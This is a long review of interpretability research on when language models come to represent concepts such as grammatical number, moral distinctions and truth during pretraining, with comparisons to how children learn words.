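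$$\pi = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(U^{\top} G U)}{\mathrm{tr}(G)} = \frac{\sum_n \lVert U^{\top} g_n \rVert^2}{\sum_n \lVert g_n \rVert^2}$$

For a single gradient of (3, 4) and a concept that lies along the first axis, the share is 9/25, or 36%. A subspace with more directions captures more of the gradient just by being larger. Wang and colleagues therefore divide by the share that a random subspace of the same size would capture on average, which is $k/d$ for $k$ directions among $d$ activations. They take the logarithm of this ratio and subtract the same quantity for a control task:

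$$\mathrm{CE} = \log_2\frac{\pi_{\text{real}}}{k_{\text{real}}/d} - \log_2\frac{\pi_{\text{control}}}{k_{\text{control}}/d}$$

The control probe learns random labels, where each word has the same label every time it occurs. It shows how much of the gradient a probe's subspace would capture if the probe had only memorised a label for each word.

Suppose a layer has 2,048 activations and the probe gives 16 directions. A random subspace of this size would capture 1/128 of the squared gradient. If the concept's subspace captures 1/16, which is 8 times as much as a random one, the first term is 3. If the control's subspace captures 1/64, which is twice as much as a random one, the second term is 1. The Concept Energy is the difference, 2, which means the concept's subspace captures four times as much as the control's.

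### Whether the loss comes before the probe

Wang and colleagues measured Concept Energy in Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B at 19 checkpoints, from step 1 to 143,000. They used 12 tasks, of which five concern how common words and short word sequences are, four concern grammar, and three concern meaning, such as the broad category of a noun. They fitted new probes at every checkpoint and estimated the gradients from 1,000 passages of Wikipedia text.

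The first clear peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest rise in decodability (the probe's score minus the control probe's score) in 11 of the 12 tasks in Pythia-410M and in 9 of 12 in Pythia-1B. In three of the other four cases, the two events were too close together to separate, and in the fourth the peak came slightly later.

This result depends on how researchers date the energy. If they use the highest peak instead of the first, energy comes before decodability in 8 tasks in one model and 7 in the other. If they use the point at which half the total energy has built up, it comes first in only 4 tasks in each model. Using the first peak favours an early date when a curve has several peaks, as about 45% of the curves for individual layers did. The evidence therefore suggests that the loss often becomes sensitive to a concept early, but most of that sensitivity may come during or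 after the probe's main improvement.

Wang and colleagues think repeated peaks may mean that training has to keep reinforcing a concept, or that a model learns it in several episodes. A later peak could also come from a change in the directions that represent the concept, since the probes are new at each checkpoint. The evidence on drift would lead us to expect such changes. And because $\pi$ is a share, it can rise when the gradient shrinks in other directions, even if the loss is no more sensitive to the concept than before.

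Concept Energy also doesn't measure whether the model relies on the concept the probe was meant to detect, and Wang and colleagues warn against citing it as evidence of this. A large gradient shows only that changing the activations along certain directions would change the loss.

### How much of a layer the output needs

To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change its activations and see how its output changes. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) did this at eight checkpoints of seven models, including three Pythia models. They split each layer's activations into components using four standard mathematical methods and gave each component a weight between 0 and 1. They then rebuilt the activations from the weighted components and ran the rest of the model on the result.

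They chose the weights to preserve a particular target while keeping the total weight small. The table shows the median results for three targets. The change in predictions is the divergence between the old and new predictions as a percentage of the model's original loss. Replacing every activation list with the average one would give a reconstruction error of 1.

| What the weights had to preserve | Share of total weight kept | Change in predictions | Reconstruction error |
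|---|---|---|---|
| The activations themselves | 73.0% | 0.9% | 0.215 |
| What a simple readout can extract | 83.4% | 1.4% | 0.270 |
| The model's own output | 6.6% | 2.0% | 0.959 |

With less than a tenth of the weight, the models made nearly the same predictions, although the rebuilt activations were almost as far from the originals as the average list would be. For small changes, Bernas and colleagues show that the change in output is approximately

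$$Q = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bar{\lambda}\,R$$

where $R$ is the squared reconstruction error and $\bar{\lambda}$ is how sensitive the later layers are, on average, in the directions of the error. A large error does little harm if it lies in directions that the later layers mostly ignore. Much of what a probe could read from a layer may therefore have little effect on the next prediction.

The exact percentages depend on how strongly the method penalises weight, and Bernas and colleagues used one penalty for all targets. The components may not correspond to concepts a person would recognise. A fourth set of weights, chosen to reconstruct the final checkpoint's activations from an earlier checkpoint's components, kept 28.6% of the weight and changed predictions by 9.3%.

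Despite its title, the study does not show when any particular concept becomes sufficient, because it doesn't follow individual components through training or set a threshold for sufficiency. Its trends also differ between models. At later checkpoints, the chosen weights changed the output more in the Pythia models but less in EuroBERT-210M, one of the other models.

### An output layer that has yet to catch up

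A model can also encode the right information but give the wrong answer because its output layer is still learning. This layer has a list of weights $w_v$ for each token $v$, and the token's score is the dot product $h \cdot w_v$, where $h$ is the last layer's activations. The model scores "are" above "is" only if $h \cdot (w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}})$ is positive.

As a simplified example, suppose $h$ is (1, 1) after a plural subject and (1, −1) after a singular one. A probe can distinguish the two cases by the second number. But if $w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}}$ is (0.2, 0), its dot product with $h$ is 0.2 in both cases, so the model always chooses "are" and is right half the time. If training changes the difference to (0.2, 1), the dot products become 1.2 and −0.8, and the model chooses "are" after plural subjects and "is" after singular ones, even though $h$ hasn't changed.

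*Learning to Read Out* finds a gap between knowledge and behaviour in Pythia-6.9B. At training step 512, a probe on the last layer's activations could classify simple sentence openings almost perfectly by whether they needed a singular or plural verb, but the model's own choices were at chance. Probes given only the words of the opening also stayed near chance, so the activations contained information that was not directly available from the words.

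The study also tested these activations with output layers from other checkpoints before the final one, and even the best did no better than chance. The activations themselves therefore probably had to change before any of these output layers could use them for this task. A later output layer did help with general next-token prediction. In Pythia-1B, replacing the step-256 output layer with the one from step 1,000 lowered the loss by 1.5 nats (about 2.2 bits).

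To test whether the output layer's learning speed matters, the study trained 31-million-parameter models that differed only in that layer's learning rate. The slower the output layer learned, the larger the early gap between what a probe could read about how common the next token was and what the model's output showed. The gap closed by step 2,048 in the slowest case and by step 1,024 in the others. By the end of training, the models' losses differed by at most 0.06 nats. Early in training, the step at which knowledge shows in behaviour can therefore depend on a setting that hardly affects the finished model, although the study ran each setting only once and at one small model size.

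### Four dates for one skill

Subject–verb agreement is one of the few skills for which researchers have evidence on all four events. The first, second and fourth rows of the table come from Wang and colleagues' measurements of Pythia-410M. The third row comes from Bayazit and colleagues' work on Pythia-1B, described earlier.

| Event | Evidence | Training step |
|---|---|---|
| The loss is sensitive to number | First peak in Concept Energy | About 360 |
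| A probe can read number | Steepest rise in decodability | About 300 |
| The model uses number | Features for plural nouns for people begin to matter | Between about 480 and 1,900 |
| Behaviour shows it | Steepest rise in accuracy on agreement tests | About 1,400 |

In this case, the energy peak did not appear before the rise in decodability, but the two were too close together to establish their order. Behaviour improved about two checkpoints later, during the early period when most of the features found by crosscoders emerge.

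The probe results may overstate how early the model learned to track the subject. A classifier that saw only the last word before the verb got 84.7% right on the probe's sentences. The probe did not clearly exceed that level until after about 1,000 steps, when it reached 93%. Some of its earlier improvement may therefore have come from using the last word rather than tracking the subject. Subtracting the control probe's score reduces this problem but may not remove it.

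Information can remain readable in a model's activations after its behaviour has stopped showing it so directly. Pythia-410M's predictions are closest to plain word frequencies at training step 256 and then move away from them, as in the models described earlier. Long afterwards, a probe can still read word frequency from the model's activations.

### How far the comparison with children holds

The strongest similarity between children and models is that both need other abilities to show what they know. A child has to retrieve a word and pronounce it, and a model needs an output layer that can turn its activations into the right token. When these abilities lag behind knowledge, a test based on output alone underestimates what the learner knows.

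Children who have been talking for years can still fail to retrieve words. Navarrete, Benavides-Varela and colleagues (2021), in *Cumulative semantic cost without successful naming*, asked 229 Italian children aged 4 to 11 to name pictures. People are usually slower to name an item, such as a truck, if they have already tried to name a related one, such as a car. The delay was about the same whether or not the child had managed to name the earlier item. This suggests that the children had accessed at least part of the earlier item's meaning even when they couldn't produce the word.

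The comparison is weaker when it equates an infant's understanding with a successful probe. An infant who looks at the banana is using the word to guide behaviour, whereas a probe can succeed with information that the model never uses. Changing a model's activations and observing its output would be a closer match for the looking test, because both show effects on behaviour. The closest match for a probe would be a classifier fitted to recordings of an infant's brain activity.

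Concept Energy has no clear counterpart in children, because nobody can compute the gradient of a child's learning with respect to a concept. The delays also differ, because children's understanding stays ahead of their speech for years, while in the Pythia models the largest gaps between activations and output appear in about the first 1% of training and have nothing to do with pronunciation.

A model could represent an alignment-relevant concept such as harm before its answers show it. A probe could also detect harm in a model's internal representations when the model doesn't use that information to answer. The second possibility deserves particular attention because probes for moral content reach high accuracy very early in training.

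## When moral concepts and truth become readable in a model

A child can learn "ball" by looking at balls, but "lie", "fair" and "guilty" don't name anything visible. Two children can watch a parent divide a cake and disagree about whether the division was fair. Whether a false statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believed and intended, so a child who had noticed only that lies are false would also call honest mistakes lies, much as the younger children described earlier accepted any nice old man as a grandpa.

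A text-only model sees neither balls nor kind acts, so moral words may be no harder for it to learn than "ball". But it could learn to tell moral words from other words well before it can tell a kind act from a cruel one, and researchers using a probe can easily confuse the two abilities.

### How children's emotion words develop

Emotion words pose a similar problem, because children have to work out what other people feel from faces, situations and talk. In *Let's Talk About Emotions*, Grosse, Streubel and colleagues (2021) presented 20 short illustrated stories to 123 German-speaking children aged 4 to 11 and to 27 adults, and asked how the child in each story felt. Some stories depicted a basic emotion such as fear, and others a more specific one such as envy.

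| Age group | Different emotion words per person | Similarity to adults' use |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 years | 4.4 | 0.33 |
| 6–7 years | 5.4 | 0.41 |
| 8–9 years | 7.0 | 0.44 |
| 10–11 years | 9.7 | 0.55 |
| Adults | 14.7 | |

Grosse and colleagues measured similarity by counting how often each age group used each of 66 words for each story, then correlating these 1,320 counts with the adults'. Even the oldest children were far from using the words as adults do.

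In the youngest group, 70% of the answers were either "sad" or a vague positive or negative word such as "good" or "bad". None of the 61 children under eight said "guilty", "shame" or "remorse". Among 10- to 11-year-olds, "guilty" made up 1.4% of answers, compared with 3.3% among adults. The children may have understood some words that they didn't say.

Children did better with words that adults apply to many different situations, although the researchers had expected specific words to be easier. At ages 4 to 5, children used these broad words more often and in a more adult-like way. They also used a word more often if adults say it a lot to young children, but this frequency didn't make their use more adult-like. The scoring may explain part of the advantage of broad words, because a word that no child in a group used was given a similarity of 0.

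Grosse's team also mapped which stories each age group tended to describe with the same word. The only clear dimension at every age was pleasant versus unpleasant. Children therefore seem to start by distinguishing good feelings from bad ones, then learn finer distinctions over many years. Saxe and colleagues' theory that broad distinctions are learned before narrow ones would predict this order.

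### The first probes across pretraining

In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) were among the first to look for such distinctions throughout a model's training. They fitted probes to 360 checkpoints of Amber, a 7-billion-parameter model, for five properties: whether an answer is true, whether a statement is toxic, whether a sentence expresses a stereotype, whether a text respects privacy, and whether it contains typing errors. For each property, probe accuracy rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated for the rest of it. Probes on the middle layers were the most accurate.

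They also found that a direction taken from the model halfway through pretraining could make the finished chat version of Amber answer more truthfully. They computed the direction by subtracting the average activations for untruthful answers from those for truthful ones, then added it to the chat version's activations as it answered questions. A judge model rated 73% of the answers truthful, compared with 39% without the direction and 70% with a direction taken from the chat version itself. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell from 37% to 34%.

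Probing accuracy is a limited way to tell when moral concepts appear in a model, though. It reaches its ceiling early, so it can't reveal later changes, and it doesn't show whether the probe has found a moral distinction or just a set of words.

### Moral words and moral contexts

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) addressed both problems using 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, saved every 1,000 steps from the untrained network to step 36,000. By then the model had been trained on about 76 billion tokens, or 2.1 million per step.

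The study compares four kinds of sentence pairs. In the simplest moral pairs, one sentence has a morally loaded verb and the other a neutral one. In what Reblitz-Richardson calls compositional pairs, both sentences describe the same act, and a milder word elsewhere in the sentence determines whether it is right or wrong. For example, lying to one's parents to protect a younger brother differs morally from lying to them to humiliate him. At each checkpoint, each layer's probe received a sentence's activations averaged over all its tokens. The table shows when accuracy, averaged over all 16 layers, first reached 70%.

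| Contrast | Example | Step | Tokens read | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Accuracy from word counts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral word | "betrayed" / "greeted" the woman | 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 96% | 86% |
| Sentiment | "excellent" / "terrible" food | 2,000 | 4.2 billion | 98% | 80% |
| Moral context | lied to "protect" / "humiliate" | 5,000 | 10.6 billion | 77% | 63% |
| Syntax | handed "the finished" / "finished the" report | 6,000 | 12.7 billion | 77% | 59% |

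The last column comes from a classifier that used only which words each sentence contained, not the model's activations. It got 86% of the moral-word sentences right, because words like "betrayed" are enough to identify the moral sentence. The probe's early success therefore shows only that the model's activations distinguish such words from neutral ones, not that they represent right and wrong.

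The easier a contrast was for the word-count classifier, the earlier the probe reached 70% on it. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the order of the four dates therefore can't establish that models learn moral words before moral contexts. The date for moral context is also approximate. It is an average over four ways of dividing the pairs into training and test sets, which individually gave dates between steps 4,000 and 7,000.

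The high accuracy of separate probes for individual moral concerns is based on very few sentences. The moral-word pairs cover six concerns from psychology's Moral Foundations Theory: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, sanctity and degradation, and liberty and oppression. At step 1,000, the probe at the best layer classified 14 of 16 test sentences correctly for harm and 12 of 16 for fairness. By step 2,000, it classified all 16 correctly for both. But the best probe for fairness also got 12 right in the untrained network, where random weights still give different words different activations.

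### How much text this takes compared with a child

Frank estimates that a child hears at most 30 to 40 million words by age three. At about 1.3 tokens per word, which is typical of English text, that is roughly 40 to 50 million tokens. OLMo-2 had processed that many within its first 25 steps. At step 1,000, when the probe could read moral words, the model had processed roughly 45 times as much text as the child hears, and at step 5,000 about 230 times as much.

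This doesn't prove that a model needs so much more language than a child to distinguish moral words. The first checkpoint after the untrained network is step 1,000, so the words may have become readable well before then. The tests also differ. A three-year-old who says "sad" has to choose the word and apply it to a situation, whereas the probe needs only a consistent difference between two sets of activations.

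### Whether the probe reads more than a list of words

A better test of moral context is whether a probe still works when the words that signal the difference are new. The compositional pairs come in four kinds, with 50 pairs of each:

- **Motive:** lying to protect or to humiliate a brother.
- **Recipient:** giving the last loaf of bread to a hungry or a wealthy stranger.
- **Consequence:** keeping a secret so that a sister stays safe or gets hurt.
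- **Role:** a judge accepting a gift to free an innocent or a guilty prisoner.

Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three of these kinds and tested it on the fourth, which shares almost none of their contrasting words. In the finished model, trained on about 2.2 trillion tokens, the probe averaged 85% on the kind left out of its training, while the word-count classifier scored 60%. A probe that had learned only which words go with which label would have scored about as low as the classifier.

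The same test on the early checkpoints gave an accuracy of 55% for the untrained network, 67% at step 2,000 and 78% at step 5,000. Accuracy levelled off near 82% by about step 9,000. Accuracy for moral context passed 70% by step 3,000, earlier than in the table. One likely reason is that the table averages over all layers, while the middle layers carry most of the information about moral context.

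The probe could transfer from one kind of pair to another by detecting pleasant and unpleasant words, without representing how they change the act. The comparison with word counts doesn't rule this out, because a word-count classifier has no information that "humiliate" and "hurt" are both unpleasant, while a model's activations may well reflect this. The recipient pairs are evidence against this explanation, since the better act in them often involves an unpleasant word, such as "hungry" or "shivering", and the probe still got at least 80% right on every kind of pair. Testing a probe trained only on sentiment, or one given only averaged word vectors, would help show whether word pleasantness explains the transfer.

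### Critical noise and the scale of activations

A moral-word probe is about 94% accurate at step 4,000 and 95% at step 36,000, so accuracy suggests that nothing changed in between. To detect later changes, Reblitz-Richardson adds random noise to the activations and measures how much it takes to break the probe. The critical noise at a layer is

$$\sigma^* = \min\{\sigma : A(h + \varepsilon) < 0.6\}, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

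Here $h$ stands for the activations of the test sentences, $\varepsilon$ is noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $A$ is the accuracy of a probe trained without noise. Suppose accuracy is 95% with noise of 0.1, 94% at 0.3, 88% at 1, 70% at 3 and 57% at 10. The critical noise is then 10, the first level tried at which accuracy falls below 60%. A high critical noise can mean that the activations for the two kinds of sentence lie far apart, or that they encode the difference in many directions.

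Late layers tolerated up to 15 times as much noise as early ones, and average critical noise fell by three-quarters after accuracy had levelled off. Most of this pattern disappeared when Reblitz-Richardson rescaled each layer's activations to the same typical size. Before rescaling, typical activations are roughly 1.0 in late layers and 0.13 in early ones, so noise of 0.5 is nearly four times the size of a typical activation in an early layer but only half the size of one in a late layer.

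| Moral-word probe | Step 4,000 | Step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94% | 95% |
| Critical noise, original activations | 18.3 | 4.7 |
| Critical noise, rescaled activations | 13.8 | 15.0 |

After rescaling, late layers tolerated only about twice as much noise as early ones, and even this difference may have other causes. The table shows that the fall in noise tolerance during training also disappeared with rescaling, presumably because the activations within each layer had become smaller. This suggests that the original measure is not safe for comparing checkpoints, even within a single layer, although Reblitz-Richardson considers it safe for that purpose.

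The best evidence that critical noise can show differences that probe accuracy misses comes from a fine-tuning experiment. Reblitz-Richardson trained three copies of the step-1,000 checkpoint on about as much additional text as a single pretraining step uses. One copy was trained on fables and fairy tales, another on Darwin, and the third on repetitive moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong". The best moral-word probes were almost equally accurate across the copies, at 74% to 75%, but average critical noise was 5.6 for the copy trained on moral statements, compared with 7.4 for fables and 6.9 for Darwin.

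Here too, the difference was exaggerated because this copy's activations were about 10% smaller than the others'. A more exact calculation with rescaled activations gave 1.37 for the moral statements and 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two texts. The 95% confidence interval for the difference from fables runs from 0.01 to 0.91, barely excluding zero. Training on repeated moral statements may therefore give a model a more fragile representation of moral words than training on stories does, but each result comes from a single training run.

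### Whether moral concerns have separate directions

A model could represent harm and fairness as separate directions in its activations, or represent both as "something moral". *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) fitted a probe for each of the six moral concerns and compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity.

In the middle of OLMo-2 1B, the average similarity between the six directions was 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees, so the concerns have largely separate directions with something in common. Reblitz-Richardson measured six non-moral contrasts, such as past versus present tense, in the same way and found an average similarity of only 0.013, so the shared part isn't a by-product of the method. It may still reflect emotion more than morality, because sentences about betrayal or cruelty are also upsetting. Separating the two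 would require non-moral contrasts that are just as emotional.

Each probe learned a direction in 2,048 dimensions from only 32 pairs of sentences and was tested on only 8 others. When Reblitz-Richardson resampled the training pairs, the directions were fairly stable from the seventh layer onwards but less stable before it.

Directions computed from different texts also agreed only weakly. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, directions from a published set of moral scenarios had similarities of 0.07 to 0.21 with those from the original pairs. These values are well above chance for vectors with so many dimensions, but low for two measurements of the same concept. Much of the disagreement could be noise, because there were only five scenarios per concern.

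Moral Foundations Theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty form one group, and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. The six directions didn't show this grouping, but the test could hardly have detected it. Six items can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.10, even if the predicted grouping fits best. The p-values in this model were between 0.40 and 0.80. The most consistent pairing was care with sanctity, which the theory puts in different groups.

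During training, the average similarity rose from 0.06 in the untrained network to 0.31 at step 2,000 and 0.34 at step 5,000, then slowly fell to 0.29 at step 36,000. The fall is consistent with a model that first learns what moral concerns share and then separates them, as children do with good and bad feelings. The earlier rise is harder to interpret because noise in the estimated directions lowers their similarity, and at the start of training the probes could detect little but noise.

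Reblitz-Richardson also looked at dilemmas that set two concerns against each other, such as one in which a nurse breaks the rules to ease a dying patient's pain. The directions for the two concerns accounted for about 12% of a dilemma's own direction, compared with 4% for two unrelated concerns. Some of the remainder probably reflects style, since the dilemmas read like short stories and the original sentences do not. A monitor built only from directions for single concerns could still miss much of what the model represents about a conflict between them.

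### Moral structure before and after chat training

These probes used pretrained models that had not yet learned to behave as assistants. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared seven such base models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to the versions their developers had trained further to follow instructions. For each of five moral concerns, they computed a direction from about 200 short scenarios. They used breaches of social convention as a control, which is stricter than using neutral sentences because such breaches are also bad behaviour.

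Yu and colleagues then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. In all 35 combinations of base model and concern, posts with the label scored higher on average along the matching direction, so this structure is present before any further training. But the separation was sometimes weak. Using the best layer for each combination, they report that a labelled post had a more than 55% chance of outscoring a comparison post in every case, compared with 50% for guessing.

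Instruction training changed the directions differently in each model family. It made care easier to separate in Llama 3.1 8B and sanctity easier to separate in Mistral 7B, but it made all five concerns harder to separate in Qwen2.5 7B. Yu and colleagues measured both versions of each model at the layer where the base model did best, which puts the instruction-trained version at a disadvantage, so the increases are more convincing than the decreases. In the two Llama models, the direction became more consistent. Before instruction training, moral posts scored below the control in a quarter to a third of the layers, and afterwards in 3% to 4%.

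### Why a model would learn to represent truth

A model has to know the capital of France to tell that "The capital of France is Rome" is false, whereas it can detect the word "betrayed" without knowing any facts. Next-token prediction doesn't directly reward truth, since the model has to predict false sentences as well as true ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) proposes that truth is useful for prediction because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, after a sentence that calls the moon landing a hoax, "flat" becomes a more likely description of the Earth.

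Their evidence from real text is indirect. In a collection of news articles, about 2% of the events mentioned were labeled as certainly not having happened, and two such events appeared in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. But an accurate report that two countries did not sign a treaty also mentions an event that didn't happen, so the labels are weak evidence about whether false statements cluster.

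To study the idea in isolation, Ravfogel and colleagues generated sequences of two facts, each with a subject and an attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability $\rho$, both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the facts can check the first pair and use the result to predict the second attribute. If there are many possible attributes, this lowers the average surprisal of the second attribute by

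$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

The saving is 1 bit if half the sequences are true but only 0.08 bits if 99% are, so checking whether a sequence is true helps little when nearly all of them are.

### How one layer can compute truth

Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how a transformer with a single layer can do this check. Let $e_x$ be the vector for subject $x$ in the input, $u_y$ the vector for attribute $y$ in the output, $y^*$ the correct attribute for $x$, and $x^*$ the subject to which $y$ belongs. After reading a subject and an attribute, the trained layer adds a multiple of

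$$\zeta = (a\,e_{x^*} - b\,e_x) + (c\,u_{y^*} - d\,u_y)$$

to the activations, where the coefficients $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are all positive. In effect, the layer compares what it expected with what it read. For "France, Paris", the two terms for France have opposite signs, as do the two terms for Paris, so they largely cancel. For "France, Rome", the four terms refer to France, Italy, Paris and Rome, and nothing cancels. If all the coefficients are 1, the squared length of $\zeta$ is 0 for the true pair and 4 for the false one.

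A linear probe can't read the length directly, because the leftover terms differ from one false pair to the next. The transformer's normalisation step solves this by dividing the activations by their overall length. As a simplified example, suppose the activations also contain a fixed component of length 1 that is the same for every pair. The overall length is then 1 after a true pair and $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ after a false one. Dividing by it leaves the fixed component at 1 after a true pair and shrinks it to 0.45 after a false one, so a linear probe can tell the pairs apart. The same scaling makes the model more confident in its memorised facts after a true pair and less confident after a false one.

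Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear probe can separate true from false pairs in this model without the normalisation step. They present the mechanism as one way a truth direction could arise. They did not find it in Pythia-6.9B, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers.

### Memorising facts before separating true from false

They also trained a less restricted one-layer model on sequences that were true 99% of the time. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches and then gave the correct attribute a probability near 1 even after a false first pair. A truth direction appeared quite abruptly, but only after about 7,500 batches, and at about the same time the model became less confident after false pairs. The direction appeared later when a higher share of the sequences were true, and never appeared when all of them were. Small transformers trained on simple English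 sentences showed the same pattern.

In Pythia-6.9B, the two stages overlap. The table shows how often the model completed a fact correctly and how well a probe distinguished true contexts (all preceding statements true) from false ones (all preceding statements false). The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a true context above a false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Training step | Tokens | Facts completed correctly | Truth probe |
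|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 1% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 billion | 24% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 21 billion | 55% | 0.67 |
| 20,000 | 42 billion | 66% | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 126 billion | 77% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 300 billion | 88% | 0.83 |

A score of 0.38 in an untrained network can only be noise, so differences of about 0.1 between checkpoints may not mean much. The overall rise is much larger. It starts only once the model has learned some facts and is still incomplete after tens of billions of tokens, whereas moral words were readable in OLMo-2 after about 2 billion. The two studies used different models and scores, but it makes sense that truth becomes readable later, because a truth probe depends on many separate facts and a moral-word probe depends mainly on vocabulary.

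Such a probe may also detect something other than truth. In the artificial data, the "true" attribute is the one that occurs most often with its subject. A model trained on ordinary text could likewise represent a popular misconception as true, and a monitor built on that direction would then fail to flag the model when it repeats the misconception.

### Representing a distinction and acting on it

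To test whether a model uses the distinctions between moral concerns when it answers, Yu and colleagues added each concern's direction to the model's activations while it filled in a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, the answers shifted as expected, roughly in proportion to the amount added. The directions can therefore influence what a model says about its values. But this doesn't show that the model relies on them without the intervention, and a model that agrees compassion matters may not act compassionately. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work that found gaps between the abstract principles models endorse and their judgments of concrete cases.

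The layers where a probe reads moral content best may not be the ones that affect output most. In an exploratory analysis of the finished OLMo-3 7B, Reblitz-Richardson found that moral-word probes worked best in the middle of the network, but changing activations affected morally relevant output most in the first layer. The analysis had no control to show that the effect was specific to moral content, and the exact layer where probes work best varies from run to run.

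A model can represent truth without stating it for a more basic reason, which is that it is trained to predict text, whether true or false. Ravfogel and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B, whose activations separate true from false statements with over 95% accuracy. They had it complete a sentence about which language a person speaks, and the correct answer was about 4.5 times less likely after two false statements than after two true ones. If falsehoods cluster in text, a good next-token predictor should behave this way, and a truth direction helps it continue false passages as well as true ones. When the researchers pushed the activations towards the average for true statements, the correct answer usually became more likely again, even after false statements.

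## How far the timing and stability of a concept can be predicted

Developers can check a concept such as harm while it is forming only if they know roughly when to look. They also need to know whether the concept they find will survive later training, including the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Researchers can roughly predict when a model will learn facts and grammar, but can hardly do so for harm or deception. The evidence on stability is more encouraging, at least for probes that detect harmful requests.

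### How often words occur, alone and together

A word's frequency largely determines when a model gets better at predicting it, as measured by a fall in surprisal, but this doesn't show when the model learns the concept behind the word. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studied whether a model represents a factual relation, such as the one between countries and their capitals, in a simple and consistent way, which is closer to studying a concept.

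When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the", let $s$ be its middle-layer activations for "Miles Davis" and $o$ the last-layer activations that produce "trumpet". Many layers lie between the two, but for some relations one formula comes close to everything they compute:

$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

Researchers obtain $W$ and $b$ from eight examples by measuring how $o$ responds to small changes in $s$. $\beta$ is a scaling constant for each relation. If the formula captures the relation, they can use it to edit $s$ so that the model gives another musician's instrument, such as "guitar". The share of such edits that work is called causality. Merullo and colleagues treat a relation with a causality score above 0.9 as nearly perfectly linear.

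They computed causality for 24 relations at eight checkpoints of two OLMo models and in the fully trained GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters. They also counted how often each subject and its answer occurred in the same stretch of training text. These counts correlated with causality at 0.82, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the answer alone. Average causality exceeded 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. This held whether a relation reached that number early or late in training.

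This allows a rough forecast. If the pairs in a relation occur together once every 50 million tokens (an invented rate), OLMo-7B should represent the relation linearly after about 50 billion tokens, and OLMo-1B after about 200 billion. Stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times in OLMo-7B's two trillion tokens, so at that rate the model would need about 95 trillion tokens to represent the relation linearly.

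A model can answer factual questions correctly without representing the facts this way. With a few examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time, although causality was only 44%. Conversely, for foods and their countries of origin, causality had reached 65% when the model answered only 42% of the questions correctly.

Merullo and colleagues only observed the frequencies, so common relations may be easier to represent for other reasons. Their first checkpoint, at 41 billion tokens, also comes long after most emergent features appear in Pythia. But the link between representations and frequency does carry over to another model. A regression fitted to OLMo-7B used the quality of GPT-J's representations to estimate how often words had occurred in GPT-J's training text. Its estimates were within a factor of ten for 65% of the words, compared with 42% when it used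 only GPT-J's probabilities and accuracy.

It is unclear what to count to get such a threshold for harm or fairness, since a harmful request need not contain the word "harm". Merullo and colleagues left out non-factual relations, such as the association of pilots with men, because "pilot" doesn't lead to "man" the way "France" leads to "Paris". Truth may be easier to forecast, because a truth probe depends on the model knowing facts. If representations of common facts become linear first, a truth probe should work better on common facts than on rare ones early in training, and researchers could test this with existing checkpoints.

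### How many words a concept combines

There is only weak evidence that a concept that depends on several words forms later than one that depends on a single word. Probes could detect moral words in OLMo-2 earlier in training than moral contexts, but differences in vocabulary may explain that order. Ge and colleagues found only a modest link between a feature's complexity and how late it peaks.

Models start to combine neighbouring words early in training. Trott and a colleague compared Pythia models' representations of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", with people's judgments of how related the meanings are. In every model they tested, the match began to improve at about step 1,000, when most of Pythia's emergent features also appear.

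In the smallest model, two attention heads (parts of a transformer that bring in information from other tokens) began to attend to words like "marinated" at the same time. Switching off such heads harmed performance more than switching off others. But in small models the heads often failed when the helpful word was in a different position, so they may have been doing little more than attending to the previous token. Heads in larger models handled such changes better.

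How a model has to process the words may therefore matter more than how many words there are. A single word can also determine whether a lie protects or humiliates someone, but to tell the two kinds of lie apart, the model has to represent what that word means for the other person.

### What the loss shows early in training

A model's average loss falls fairly smoothly even while its activations go through distinct stages, so the loss curve is a poor guide to when a concept forms. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how many directions a model's activations make use of. If $p_i$ is the share of the variance that lies along the $i$-th main direction, the effective number of directions is

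$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Four directions with equal shares of the variance give a value of 4. If one direction has 97% of the variance and the other three have 1% each, the value is about 1.2.

In OLMo-2 and Pythia models, this number collapsed while the learning rate was rising, then grew two- to threefold, and later shrank. As it grew, the models' predictions increasingly resembled the statistics of short word sequences. That resemblance then levelled off, and at about the same time the models' accuracy on trivia questions rose suddenly.

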